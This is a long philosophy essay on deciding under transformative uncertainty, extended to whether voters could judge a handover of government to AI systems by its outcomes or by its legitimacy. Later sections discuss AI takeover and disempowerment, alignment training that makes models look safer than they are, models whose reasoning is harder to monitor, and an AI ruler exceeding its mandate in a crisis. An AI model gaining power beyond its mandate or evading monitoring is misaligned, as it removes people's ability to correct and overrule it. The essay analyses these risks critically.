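Duties to bring about good results, or to prevent bad ones, require the most forecasting. Harman gives two cases where moral considerations settle that a woman should not conceive. In one, the child would have a very short, joyless life full of suffering. In the other, relatives in the woman's care would not have enough food and their health would be in serious danger. Harman supposes that the woman knows these things, but in real life she would have to predict them. Such predictions are often possible, and food is easier to predict than feelings, but if she can't make them, she can't tell what her duty is.

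So only reasons that depend on the act itself require no forecasting, and there are fewer of these than it might seem. A rule against killing is about acts, but whether rolling a boulder down a hill kills anyone depends on where it lands. Some promises also require forecasting. If the woman promised to be there whenever her sister needed her, she can't tell whether having a baby would break the promise without some idea of how demanding the baby and her sister would be.

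Most people also think that it can be right to break a promise if enough good depends on it. Suppose the woman should keep her promise unless breaking it would do at least 100 points more good. To know that she should keep it, she has to know that having a child now would not be 100 points better than waiting. This is easier than knowing which option is better, since a rough upper limit is enough. But Paul could reply that she can't set even a rough limit on how good parenthood might feel. Only someone who treats the constraint as absolute, so that no result could justify breaking it, can ignore the results completely.

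### Taking someone else's word

A person who can't predict the results herself can ask other people, as Dougherty and colleagues recommend. Harman calls this relying on "moral testimony", meaning what people say about the value of an experience or a way of life. She imagines Cecile, who can't picture being as devoted to anyone, or as short of sleep, as parents seem to be. A trusted adviser tells Cecile that the vast majority of people with her type of personality and in her situation have richer lives because they became parents. If this is true and Cecile has good reason to trust the adviser, Harman thinks Cecile can know it and can rationally decide to have a child.

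Cecile may be poorly informed. Her friends may not have told her how hard they found breastfeeding, and she may never have heard how common postpartum depression is. Harman replies that this makes the decision worse but not irrational, because whether a decision is rational depends on the evidence the person has.

Cecile's adviser tells her about the results of having a child, so his advice doesn't show that duties can settle her choice. But "moral testimony" more often means testimony about what is right or wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether people should rely on that. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) surveys reasons for doubt. There may be no moral knowledge, or one person may be unable to pass it to another just by telling them. It may also be better for people to understand for themselves why an act is wrong, and relying on others may damage their character. In *In defense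 of moral testimony*, Sliwa (2017) argues that moral testimony doesn't deserve its bad reputation.

In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019), Harman agrees that people can gain moral knowledge from what others tell them, but argues that a false moral belief does not excuse wrongdoing. Following bad advice about duties therefore carries a risk of blame that following bad advice about happiness doesn't. If Cecile's adviser is wrong about how much she will value parenthood, she may have made a rational choice that turned out badly. But if he wrongly tells her that it is fine to deceive her partner and she does, then on Harman's view she is still to blame.

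Advice about duties has an advantage in a transformative choice, because someone who hasn't had the experience may still be able to give it. A childless uncle can't tell Cecile from experience what parenthood is worth, but he may be as good as any parent at judging whether her promise still binds her. She also doesn't have to wonder whether becoming a parent has changed his values.

### When the facts about the act are uncertain

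People can be unsure whether an act would break a constraint even when they don't need to predict anything. For example, the woman may not remember exactly what her partner said last year, and so not know whether he released her from her promise. She may be able to find out by asking him, whereas nobody can tell her exactly what being a parent would feel like. But sometimes people have to act before they can find out.

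In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Michael Smith and Frank Jackson argue that uncertainty is a serious problem for theories with absolute constraints. They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. You can save them only by shooting him, and you don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose your theory forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever the results, but allows killing an attacker to save his victims. Whether you may shoot then depends on the skier's intention, which you don't know.

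If the slightest chance that an apparent attacker is innocent ruled out shooting him, a theory based on duties and rights would forbid almost all killing in defence of others. A similar rule against punishing the innocent would forbid convicting anyone, because no court is completely certain. The natural alternative is a threshold that lets a person act if she is sure enough that she is not breaking the constraint. But a threshold can allow each of two acts and forbid doing both, because the chance of breaking the constraint at least once is higher for the pair than for either act alone.

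Suppose the executor of an estate is selling her late aunt's paintings, and that she may act only if she is at least 95% sure that she is wronging nobody. She is 96% sure that a landscape was her aunt's and not on loan from a neighbour. She is also 96% sure that a portrait was not on loan from a cousin, and whether one painting was on loan has no bearing on the other. Each sale passes the test. But her confidence that selling both would wrong nobody is only

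0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, or 92.16%

so selling both fails. It seems that she may sell the landscape whether or not she sells the portrait, and may sell the portrait whether or not she sells the landscape, but may not sell both.

If she were surer about each painting, the same problem would arise with a larger number of paintings. At 99% sure about every painting, she could sell five of them, because 0.99⁵ is about 0.951, but not six, because 0.99⁶ is about 0.941. If she said that selling some paintings makes it wrong to sell the next one, then two executors with one painting each could sell both, while one executor with both paintings could not, even though the possible owners would face the same risks.

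### Ways out

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2019) that constraints protect individual people, so there is no need to add up risks to different people. The neighbour and the cousin each face a 4% chance of losing a painting they own. The executor has a 7.84% chance of wronging at least one of them, but neither faces that combined risk, so neither can complain about it. If both paintings might belong to the neighbour, he would face the whole 7.84% himself, and it would make sense to forbid selling both.

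This seems right when only a few people are involved, but it is harder to accept when there are many. An auction house that sold 1,000 such paintings, each with a different possible owner, could expect about 40 to belong to someone else. It would be practically certain to wrong somebody, although no owner faced more than a 4% risk. Similarly, courts are bound to convict some innocent people over the years. Most people don't conclude that courts should stop convicting anyone, which gives some support to Aboodi and colleagues. But people do expect courts to look for and correct their mistakes.

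Another suggestion is to ignore any wrong that is improbable enough. One difficulty, discussed in *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022), is that the verdict can depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. If the limit is 5%, the executor can't ignore the 7.84% chance of wronging someone. But that chance is made up of a 3.84% chance that only the landscape was on loan, a 3.84% chance that only the portrait was, and a 0.16% chance that both were. Each of these is under 5%, so she can ignore them all if she considers them separately.

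Many philosophers believe that people have a right not to be harmed and also a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm. It is hard to say what the second right involves, because almost everything people do puts somebody at slight risk. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) proposes rethinking what risk is by distinguishing risk that depends on how probable the harm is from risk that depends on how normal it would be for the harm to happen. A careful driver in a well-kept car will hit a pedestrian only if something abnormal happens, such as a sudden brake failure. Someone who points a gun with one bullet in a million chambers at a stranger and pulls the trigger could kill him without anything abnormal happening, even if the probability of death is no higher.

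Thinking about risk in this way could help the executor. If selling either painting could wrong an owner only because of something abnormal, such as a forged receipt, the same is true of selling both, so the risks don't add up as probabilities do. But this is less useful for an act that nobody has performed before, because we may not be able to tell what would be normal.

The executor could also treat the constraint as a heavy weight instead of an absolute bar. Suppose that wronging an owner counts as −100 and that each sale does 5 points of good. The risk of wronging an owner then counts as −4 for one sale, against 5 points of good, and as −8 for two sales, against 10 points of good. If she may sell one painting, she may sell both, so the contradiction disappears. But she now has to know how much good the sales would do. A prospective parent reasoning this way would need to know how good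 having a child would be, and the constraint was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Choosing among the permitted options

Constraints mostly rule out actions. Harman takes Paul's argument to be about a woman who knows that having a child and not having one are both morally permissible for her. Even if she has considered every promise she has made and everyone whose rights are at stake, she still has to choose.

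Some duties require a particular option. Barnes's queen may owe her country an heir, and a woman who has promised her partner that they will try for a baby may have to try. Harman also mentions two philosophers whose views would affect every prospective parent. David Benatar holds that having children is always wrong, because the harms a child will suffer count against creating her, while the benefits don't count in favour. Seana Shiffrin thinks that having children is morally problematic because nobody can get the child's consent beforehand. If Benatar is right, nobody needs to know what parenthood is like to decide whether to have a child. Harman assumes he is wrong, since she supposes that a woman can know it is permissible for her to have a child.

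Even without Benatar's view, constraints tend to favour leaving things as they are. Staying childless rarely breaks a promise or takes what belongs to someone else. A woman who avoided every act that might wrong somebody would usually remain childless, but this would give her no reason to think a childless life was better for her or anyone else.

Harman points out that moral reasons can still matter when both options are permissible. Even if a woman has no duty to have a child, having one might make her partner very happy. But to weigh this reason, she has to predict how happy he would be. McQueen suggests that someone whose commitments support both options, such as a woman who values both family life and travelling alone, could let her curiosity about parenthood decide between them. This gives Paul's solution a modest role and avoids the objection that curiosity is a poor reason for having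 a child, because the woman would have other reasons too.

If the partner who held her to a promise says he would now like a baby, the promise no longer rules out having one. It isn't a reason to have one either, so she still has to decide whether she wants to be a parent.

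## What would one have to know to judge an AI handover by its outcomes?

Suppose a country's voters are deciding whether to give AI systems the final say over its laws, courts and budget, with no easy way to take it back. Dougherty and colleagues did not write about AI, but their reply to Paul suggests that the voters could estimate how good life under such a government would feel. Chang's reply suggests that they could compare health, safety and income under AI and human rule without knowing what living under either would feel like.

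Either way, the voters would need a way to measure how good a result is and a probability for each result they can foresee. They would also need reason to think that the systems would keep pursuing good results once nobody could overrule them. Paul's examples don't raise this last requirement, because an experience such as parenthood has no goals that could change.

### Is rule by AI wholly new?

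Chang's exception for capacities that no human has ever used doesn't seem to cover life under AI rule. Such a life would not give anyone a new sense, and people already know its main elements. Everyone has obeyed laws they had no part in making. Children depend on their parents to make decisions for them, and many nursing home residents depend on staff in the same way. Coups and conquests have deprived whole populations of political influence, and many of those people have described what it was like.

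The voters can use this evidence as a newcomer to Vegemite uses her experience of soy sauce and anchovies. But the combination is new, and one difference could matter a great deal. Human rulers have always needed something from the people they ruled, such as taxes and soldiers, and a nursing home needs its residents' fees. AI systems that could do all of a country's work would not need these things from people. If powerless people were sometimes treated tolerably because their rulers needed them, their accounts would make AI rule look better than it would be. Their accounts could also make it look worse, since many rulers treated people badly to get work out of them, and AI systems would have no use for forced labour.

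Unlike prospective parents, who can ask other parents, the voters also have no one to ask who has lived under AI rule. The whole country would find out together, so a wrong forecast would hurt everyone at once, and the risk would not average out across the population.

Chang's exception therefore doesn't apply, and the voters can make a very rough guess at how AI rule would feel. Because the guess is so rough, they have a reason to rely more on things they can value in advance.

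### Measuring a good result

Judging an AI handover by its outcomes requires more than data on income and life expectancy, since both could be high in a society that many people would not want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over the direction of their civilisation. The paper scores human agency separately, from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong influence. A low score indicates a permanent loss only if people have also lost every realistic means of getting their influence back. The score depends on a judgement about which kinds of influence matter, and a single number doesn't show how influence is spread among people.

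The voters would then have to decide how bad a low score is. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people lose power compared with AI systems but may still be well off, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Almost everyone would count the absolute kind as a disaster, but a better forecast would not settle how bad the relative kind is. A hedonist would object to it only if it made people unhappy, whereas someone who values self-government for its own sake would count it as a serious loss even if everyone was content.

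Asking people afterwards whether they were satisfied would not show whether the handover had gone well either. They might have come to value what they had, as new vampires do. AI systems that aimed at high satisfaction could also achieve it by changing what people wanted, and the survey results would look the same as if the systems had improved people's lives.

Any measure also has to reach people in time and without distortion. Chin and colleagues list reasons a society can fail to notice that it is missing its goals, including biased information, overly coarse figures, and indicators that lag behind events. A lagging indicator is harmless if people can still change course when it moves. Suppose that under AI rule fewer and fewer people learned how to run a hospital or a court. Patients and litigants might notice nothing for thirty years, and by then the country might be unable to govern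 itself. The AI systems would probably also collect and publish the figures people used to judge them.

### What makes a government serve its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about people gradually losing influence without anyone deciding that they should. Its argument also applies to a deliberate handover, because it concerns why societies serve their members at all. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people have influence not only through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but also because society can't run without them.

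AI could weaken that influence in several areas at once. Firms that no longer need workers have less reason to pay or listen to them. AI systems could produce much of what people read and watch, and could exploit people's weaknesses to hold their attention. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' taxes. It could become efficient and even look benevolent while giving citizens no real say. These losses could reinforce one another, since people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their income.

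*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that this could begin before AI systems work alone. People will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, more and more of the economy's important work will drift away from those values, even if no AI system seeks power.

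After a complete handover, people would lose both kinds of influence, because they could not vote the AI systems out and the systems would not need their work. A human dictator who lets the harvest fail may lose the army's support, but an AI government with automated factories and police would not run that risk. How people fared would depend almost entirely on the systems' goals.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise to resist, which could slow or reverse the process. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's image, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

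This is a good objection to any forecast that treats human powerlessness as the natural end of current trends. It is less reassuring about a handover, because people would already have given up the authority to reverse it. The same point also makes forecasting harder. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Fear of AI rule could similarly cause a civil conflict before the systems had governed anything. The chance of a peaceful handover therefore depends partly on how likely people think it is.

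### Would the systems keep pursuing good results?

Since so much would depend on the systems' aims, the voters would want to know how reliably developers can give an AI system the aims they intend. Developers try to do this through *alignment training*. This training may not carry over, or generalise, to situations unlike those in training, and a government meets such situations all the time.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training models on cases much like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their results on the test but not on separate audits. Such training could make a model look safer without making it much safer. Other kinds of training did carry over, including training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably.

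*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can learn different values from it, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. The paper used this effect to reduce misbehaviour substantially, but the effect also means that someone who knew only about the later training could not tell which values a model had learned from it.

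Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside AI models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*). Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey also warned that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

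These findings concern the models of 2026, and much of the evidence comes from one company's work on its own models. A country would presumably hand power to later systems with better training. Lindsey was also explaining a team's priorities and gave no general failure rate from which to calculate a probability. The findings show that present methods can't give the voters the confidence they need, but not whether future methods could.

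Good aims would not be enough if the systems governed badly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Much of governing is open-ended too. A pension reform, for example, has no correct answer to check it against, and its effects may take forty years to appear.

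AI can fail outside the laboratory even at a task with a clear right answer. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Neither example shows that AI will always govern poorly, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their tests. But a voter should not infer from an AI system's success in mathematics that it would be good at running a country.

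### The case that AI would govern better

The best argument for a handover starts from how dangerous human government is. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, points out that there are still enough nuclear warheads to destroy every city with more than 100,000 people. At least twice, one person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. Human rulers also take bribes, favour their relatives and neglect people not yet born. An AI government might do none of these things, and it could read every letter a citizen sent.

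Suppose, to use invented figures, that human government carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is then

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

If a handover carried a one-time 10% risk of an equally bad catastrophe and then removed the danger for good, it would be a much safer choice. Someone who rejects AI rule because it is risky has to compare its risks with those of human rule, which can be easy to overlook because they are familiar.

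The argument depends on people having no other way to reduce the yearly risk. But AI systems could help detect a false missile warning, or draft a better treaty, while people still made the final decisions. If such advice cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe over the century would fall to about 10%, the same as with the handover, and people would still govern themselves. The case for a handover is therefore strongest where people would ignore good advice, for instance because two rival states each refuse to disarm first.

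Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, offers some support for the idea that an AI system could have better values than a person. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger compares the "coherent extrapolated volition" of the model Claude 3 Opus with that of a median human, which is roughly what each would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. Hubinger finds the choice close but would probably pick Claude.

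This falls well short of a case for AI rule. Hubinger remains very worried about whether future systems, the ones a country would be handing power to, will be aligned. An AI government would also have to do better than a whole constitutional system, not just better than a median human. Constitutions divide power among parliaments, courts and voters so that no single person's values decide everything, and they provide ways to remove people who turn out to be worse than they seemed.

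### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nielsen recounts that the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They believed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would play no part in the explosion, but it reacted. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation.

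Several years earlier, physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not. They had thought of this outcome, so they could examine it and estimate its probability. The designers of Castle Bravo could not do the same for a runaway lithium-7 reaction, because they had not considered it.

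Decision theorists call this *unawareness*. Unlike someone facing ordinary uncertainty, who at least knows what might happen, someone who is unaware of an outcome has not thought of it, so she gives it neither a value nor a probability. Unawareness also differs from the ignorance in Paul's examples. A woman who doesn't know what parenthood feels like still knows that she might become a parent.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022) argue in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning* that the two problems are nevertheless closely related. They think a transformative choice is best understood as one in which a person expects her awareness to grow. As Villiger explains in a survey of the debate, this means that the set of outcomes she considers possible will expand. A prospective parent, for example, might expect to discover kinds of joy and worry that she can't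 now describe, so she knows that her list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

A country considering a handover is in the same position. Its voters can imagine AI systems that neglect them or make them rich. They can also be fairly sure that AI rule would lead to some situations nobody has imagined, just as nobody in 1800 could have listed the effects of television on elections. They could add "something else" to their forecast, but they would have to decide how likely it is and how good or bad it would be on average.

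### How much the missing outcomes matter

Suppose the voters give human government a value of 0 and make the following forecast of a handover. (All the figures are invented.)

| Outcome of the handover | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People are richer, healthier and safer | 70% | +50 | +35 |
| Life is about as good as before | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| People are poor and can't do anything about it | 8% | −100 | −8 |
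| Something nobody has listed | 2% | unknown | unknown |
| Total for the listed outcomes | 98% | | +27 |

If the unlisted outcomes have an average value of *x*, the expected value of the handover is 27 + 0.02*x*. This is negative only if *x* is below −1,350, which is more than thirteen times as bad as the worst listed outcome. The handover therefore looks like a good choice.

But the 2% is a guess. If the voters raise it to 20%, the listed outcomes share the remaining 80%. To keep the relative chances of those outcomes the same, the voters multiply each chance by 80/98, which reduces the listed outcomes' total from 27 to about 22. The unlisted outcomes then need an average value of only about −110 to reverse the result, which is hardly worse than the worst outcome on the list.

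| Probability of an unlisted outcome | Total for the listed outcomes | Average unlisted value that reverses the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 27.0 | −1,350 |
| 5% | 26.2 | about −523 |
| 10% | 24.8 | about −248 |
| 20% | 22.0 | about −110 |

This resembles Paul's claim that an unknown experience could outweigh everything known, except that here the voters have not thought of what might outweigh the rest. To estimate the chance of this, they could look at how often experts failed to foresee the main effects of earlier upheavals, such as revolutions or industrialisation. If the experts failed in one out of five, 20% would be a better guess than 2%. But people will disagree about which upheavals are similar enough to count.

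Even −1,350 may be less extreme than it looks. Suppose the −100 stands for a century of poverty and powerlessness. A handover is hard to undo, so these conditions could last much longer. If each century counts equally, fourteen centuries come to −1,400, which is enough to reverse the result at 2%.

But some unlisted outcomes could be wonderful. AI systems might find ways of living that people would love and have never imagined. Only the average value of the unlisted outcomes matters, and a voter who has no idea whether they would be good or bad might set it at 0. The decision would then depend on the listed outcomes alone.

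Human government also has outcomes that nobody has listed, and giving it a value of 0 ignores them. A list of its possible outcomes written in 1900 would probably have left out nuclear weapons. If surprises were equally likely and equally bad under human and AI government, they would cancel out in the comparison.

The best reason to expect worse surprises after a handover is that people could no longer respond to them. CFCs, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are one of Nielsen's examples of well-intended inventions that did great harm. When scientists discovered that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out. After a handover, the AI systems would decide how to respond to such a discovery. They might respond faster than any government has, but only if they cared about the damage. Unlisted outcomes therefore count against a handover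 mainly to the extent that people can't trust the systems' aims.

The listed values are also open to dispute. In the 70% outcome, people are prosperous but have no say in how their country is run. A voter who thinks losing self-government would make this outcome 45 points worse should value it at 5, not 50. The listed total is then 0.7 × 5 − 8 = −4.5, and the handover is a bad choice even without any surprises. The total stays positive only if this outcome is worth more than about 11.

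### Effects over centuries

The voters could list every result for the next fifty years and still know almost nothing about the next thousand. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that people know just as little about the long-term results of nearly all actions. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything people do affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so small acts can have enormous effects that nobody could foresee. If the rightness of an act depends on all its effects, people seem to have no idea which acts are right.

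A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would. Hilary Greaves, in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, accepts something like this for simple cases. Helping an old woman across the road or leaving her on the pavement could lead to a disaster centuries later, but we have no reason to think either is more likely to.

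Greaves thinks the reply fails in complex cases, where people have definite reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones and don't know how to weigh them. For example, a charity that hands out mosquito nets saves children from malaria. It may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would help later generations and that it would harm them. These arguments don't simply cancel, because they are about different effects.

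A handover is a complex case because there are specific reasons on opposite sides. AI rule might prevent nuclear wars for a thousand years. It might also preserve the moral mistakes of its designers, as an AI government set up in 1700 might have preserved slavery. Voters who gave these reasons equal weight merely because they could not compare them would be making up a number.

One response is to choose using the best estimate available, however shaky, because the long run matters just as much if we refuse to estimate it. But two careful voters might make very different estimates, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

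Another response is to look for choices whose long-run effects are easier to predict. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the view that some actions can set civilisation on a lasting path. A handover could be one of them. If AI systems pursued the same goal for centuries, their rule might be easier to predict than a long series of human governments, each of which could undo the work of the last. But people could predict it only if they knew the goal and knew that it would not change.

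### Asking AI for the forecast

The voters would probably ask AI systems to help them predict the results of a handover. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, published in May 2026, explains why a precise prediction can make a future seem more settled than it is. A system may estimate a student's chance of finding a job quite well, but it can't tell her what it will mean to become the person who has that job. A margin of error doesn't solve this, because it only covers whether she will get the job, not what the job will be worth to her.

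The paper's other point is that AI can change the future it helps people plan for. Its example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the subject valuable. Within a few years, AI has taken over the simpler programming tasks, and beginners have to compete harder for jobs. Forecasts of AI rule could fail in the same way if they relied on how people behaved before it began.

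The paper's warning about precise predictions also applies to the table of invented figures. If an AI system had produced the 70%, the +50 and the 2%, they might have looked like measurements, even though by definition nobody had studied the outcomes the 2% covered. The paper calls for "existential honesty", which would require such a system to state what it can't know, which values it has assumed and which alternatives its advice makes harder to see.

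The voters should give AI forecasts some weight. If a system had predicted crop failures and epidemics accurately for twenty years, its predictions of them under its own rule would deserve attention. Its predictions of how much people would come to value that rule would deserve less, because nobody could have tested such predictions. The forecaster would also have a conflict of interest, since it, or a system much like it, would gain power if the voters believed it.

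A country might also never face the decision clearly. The paper takes three terms from Ullmann-Margalit. People *opt* when they confront a life-changing choice as their own, they are *converted* when pressure pushes them into new values, and they *drift* when they take small steps without noticing that they are committing themselves. Suppose ministries had followed AI advice for so long that no official could still draft a budget. A referendum on a handover might then look like opting, but the country would already have drifted most of the way and would find it very hard to vote no.

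### Trying it for a limited time

People who can't predict the results of a choice can sometimes make a smaller one and learn from it. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. It considers this especially attractive where nobody is yet wise enough to know the right decision. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later.

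A country could similarly let AI systems run its electricity grid for five years, then its tax system, and see what happened. Each trial would provide the reports that the voters now lack. It would also reveal some surprises while people could still deal with them, and the next forecast could include them.

Such a trial would not be a handover, because people would keep the final say. Keeping it makes the trial safe but limits what they could learn. A system that people can switch off has a reason to behave well whether or not its aims are good, and that reason would disappear if they gave up the power to switch it off. Ten successful years of running the grid and the tax system would be strong evidence that the systems were competent, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat people who could no longer remove them.

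## Can an AI handover be judged by justice before anyone knows its results?

Suppose a president signs a decree that gives AI systems the final say over a country's laws, courts and budget, without asking parliament or the voters. People could object the next morning that she had no right to do it, before knowing how well the systems would govern. Similarly, people can see that a woman was wrong to pay for a fertility treatment with her brother's money without knowing how the treatment turned out.

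This objection is about *legitimacy*. A government is legitimate if it has the right to rule and not just the power to. Some philosophers think this right depends on how well a government rules. Others think it depends on how the government got its power and whether people can check it.

Some complaints about justice require a forecast. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes justice, or "who owes what to whom", from democracy, or "who has political power over whom", and notes that both ideals can apply to procedures or to outcomes. Someone who worries that AI rule would leave the poor with too little is worried about an outcome, and has to predict it like any other.

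### Power for whoever uses it best

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks people have a right to political power only to the extent that giving it to them has the best results overall. Most people agree that nobles aren't born with a right to rule. Arneson thinks it is equally wrong to claim that every citizen is born with a right to an equal say.

The best argument for this view is that a vote is power over other people. A voter helps decide how much tax her neighbours pay and which of them go to prison. Her neighbours have good reason to care more about how well she uses this power than about how much it means to her. If AI systems would use the power better, on this view they should have it, even if nobody voted to give it to them.

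In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. For example, a hiker who wants to get home alive does better to follow a mountain guide through fog. Raz adds that deciding well must matter more than deciding for yourself, so the guide has no authority over whom the hiker marries, even if the guide would choose better than she would.

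Under this condition, someone who accepts Raz's view can reject part of a handover without forecasting its results. She might think, for example, that a people should write its own constitution even if it does so badly. For the rest of the handover, she needs to know whether people would do better by obeying the AI systems.

*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test doesn't capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate. For example, an economist might be able to set her own taxes more wisely than parliament does, but most people think she still has to pay what parliament decides.

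Raz holds that people can judge an authority by its record without following its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that this would work for a ruler far more capable than its subjects. People would need good measures of its performance, but the ruler might be the only one able to tell whether the measures were good. This is a serious problem for goods that are hard to measure, such as a healthy culture, but less so for famine, because people can tell for themselves whether they are hungry.

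### Equal say, acceptable reasons and unchecked power

Rost explains that Thomas Christiano thinks institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise. Giving everyone one vote does this. An AI system that gave everyone's interests exactly equal weight would not meet this standard if its subjects had no way to see that it did so.

The political theorist Valentini gives another reason to value an equal say for its own sake. She thinks justice itself requires democracy when people disagree deeply and reasonably about what justice requires. If they disagreed only slightly, democracy would be valuable at most for its results. Voters considering a handover could easily disagree deeply, for instance about whether prosperity would make up for the loss of self-government.

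In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund supposes for the sake of argument that some people are wiser than others and would do what they thought best, but he denies that this would entitle them to rule. A surgeon may know better than you do whether you need an operation, but she still needs your consent.

Some supporters of powerful AI seem to miss this distinction. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton asking, "why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" Estlund would answer that being right doesn't make someone the boss. This answer matters more for AI than for human experts. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people knows enough to be trusted as guardians of everyone else. Rost points out that a superintelligent system might know enough, so opponents of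 AI rule would need a different argument.

Estlund requires a government's power to have a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept. He argues that giving extra votes to educated people fails this requirement even if they would make better laws, because someone could reasonably suspect that the educated come disproportionately from certain groups and that this distorts their judgement. A voter could similarly suspect that an AI system's developers had given it a bias that no test had detected, and her objection would count even if she were wrong.

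Philip Pettit is concerned with *domination*, which occurs when one agent can interfere in another's choices and the other has no control over that power. A slave whose master is kind and never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start giving them at any time. Rost argues that, by this standard, even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

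In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) says Pettit's definition may cover democracy too, since each citizen lives under laws that other people can make against her will. Estlund doesn't think democracy frees people from one another's power. Democracy may be justified because this power is symmetrical, in that nobody has legal power over anyone who doesn't have the same power over them. Under AI rule, the systems would have power over people without people having the same power over them.

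### What people would have to know first

Each view requires voters to know different things before a handover:

| What makes rule legitimate | What voters can judge at once | What they must still predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has the best results (Arneson) | Almost nothing | All the important results of both AI rule and human rule |
| It helps people act on their own reasons (Raz) | Which decisions people should make for themselves | Whether people would do better by obeying the systems |
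| It openly treats people as equals (Christiano) | Whether everyone had an equal say in the transfer | Whether people could still see that the systems treated them as equals |
| Every reasonable person can accept its justification (Estlund) | Whether anyone has a reasonable objection now | Whether people would have reasonable objections to how the systems ruled |
| Nobody has unchecked power (Pettit) | Whether the transfer ends people's power to overrule the systems | Whether any power that people kept would work in practice |

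Christiano, Estlund and Pettit would all have grounds to condemn the president's decree before anyone knows its results. Pettit's view also rules out a complete handover that everyone voted for, because a handover by definition takes away people's final say.

A forecast is needed when a government proposes a more limited handover and promises that people will keep control. Rost examines a proposal of this kind, which gives a superintelligent system authority over one area, such as checking that countries keep to treaties. People can suspend or end its role, and they must renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job.

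Even so, its powers could grow in three ways. Parliaments impressed by its results could vote to give it more work, and each vote could be democratic. It could exceed its mandate in a crisis, and people might approve afterwards because it had succeeded. The limits of its area might also be unclear, since treaties affect trade, which affects almost everything else.

Rost compares this with the dictators whom the Roman Senate appointed in emergencies for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The arrangement worked partly because he was not much more capable than the people around him and would have suffered for staying on. A superintelligent system might face no such pressure.

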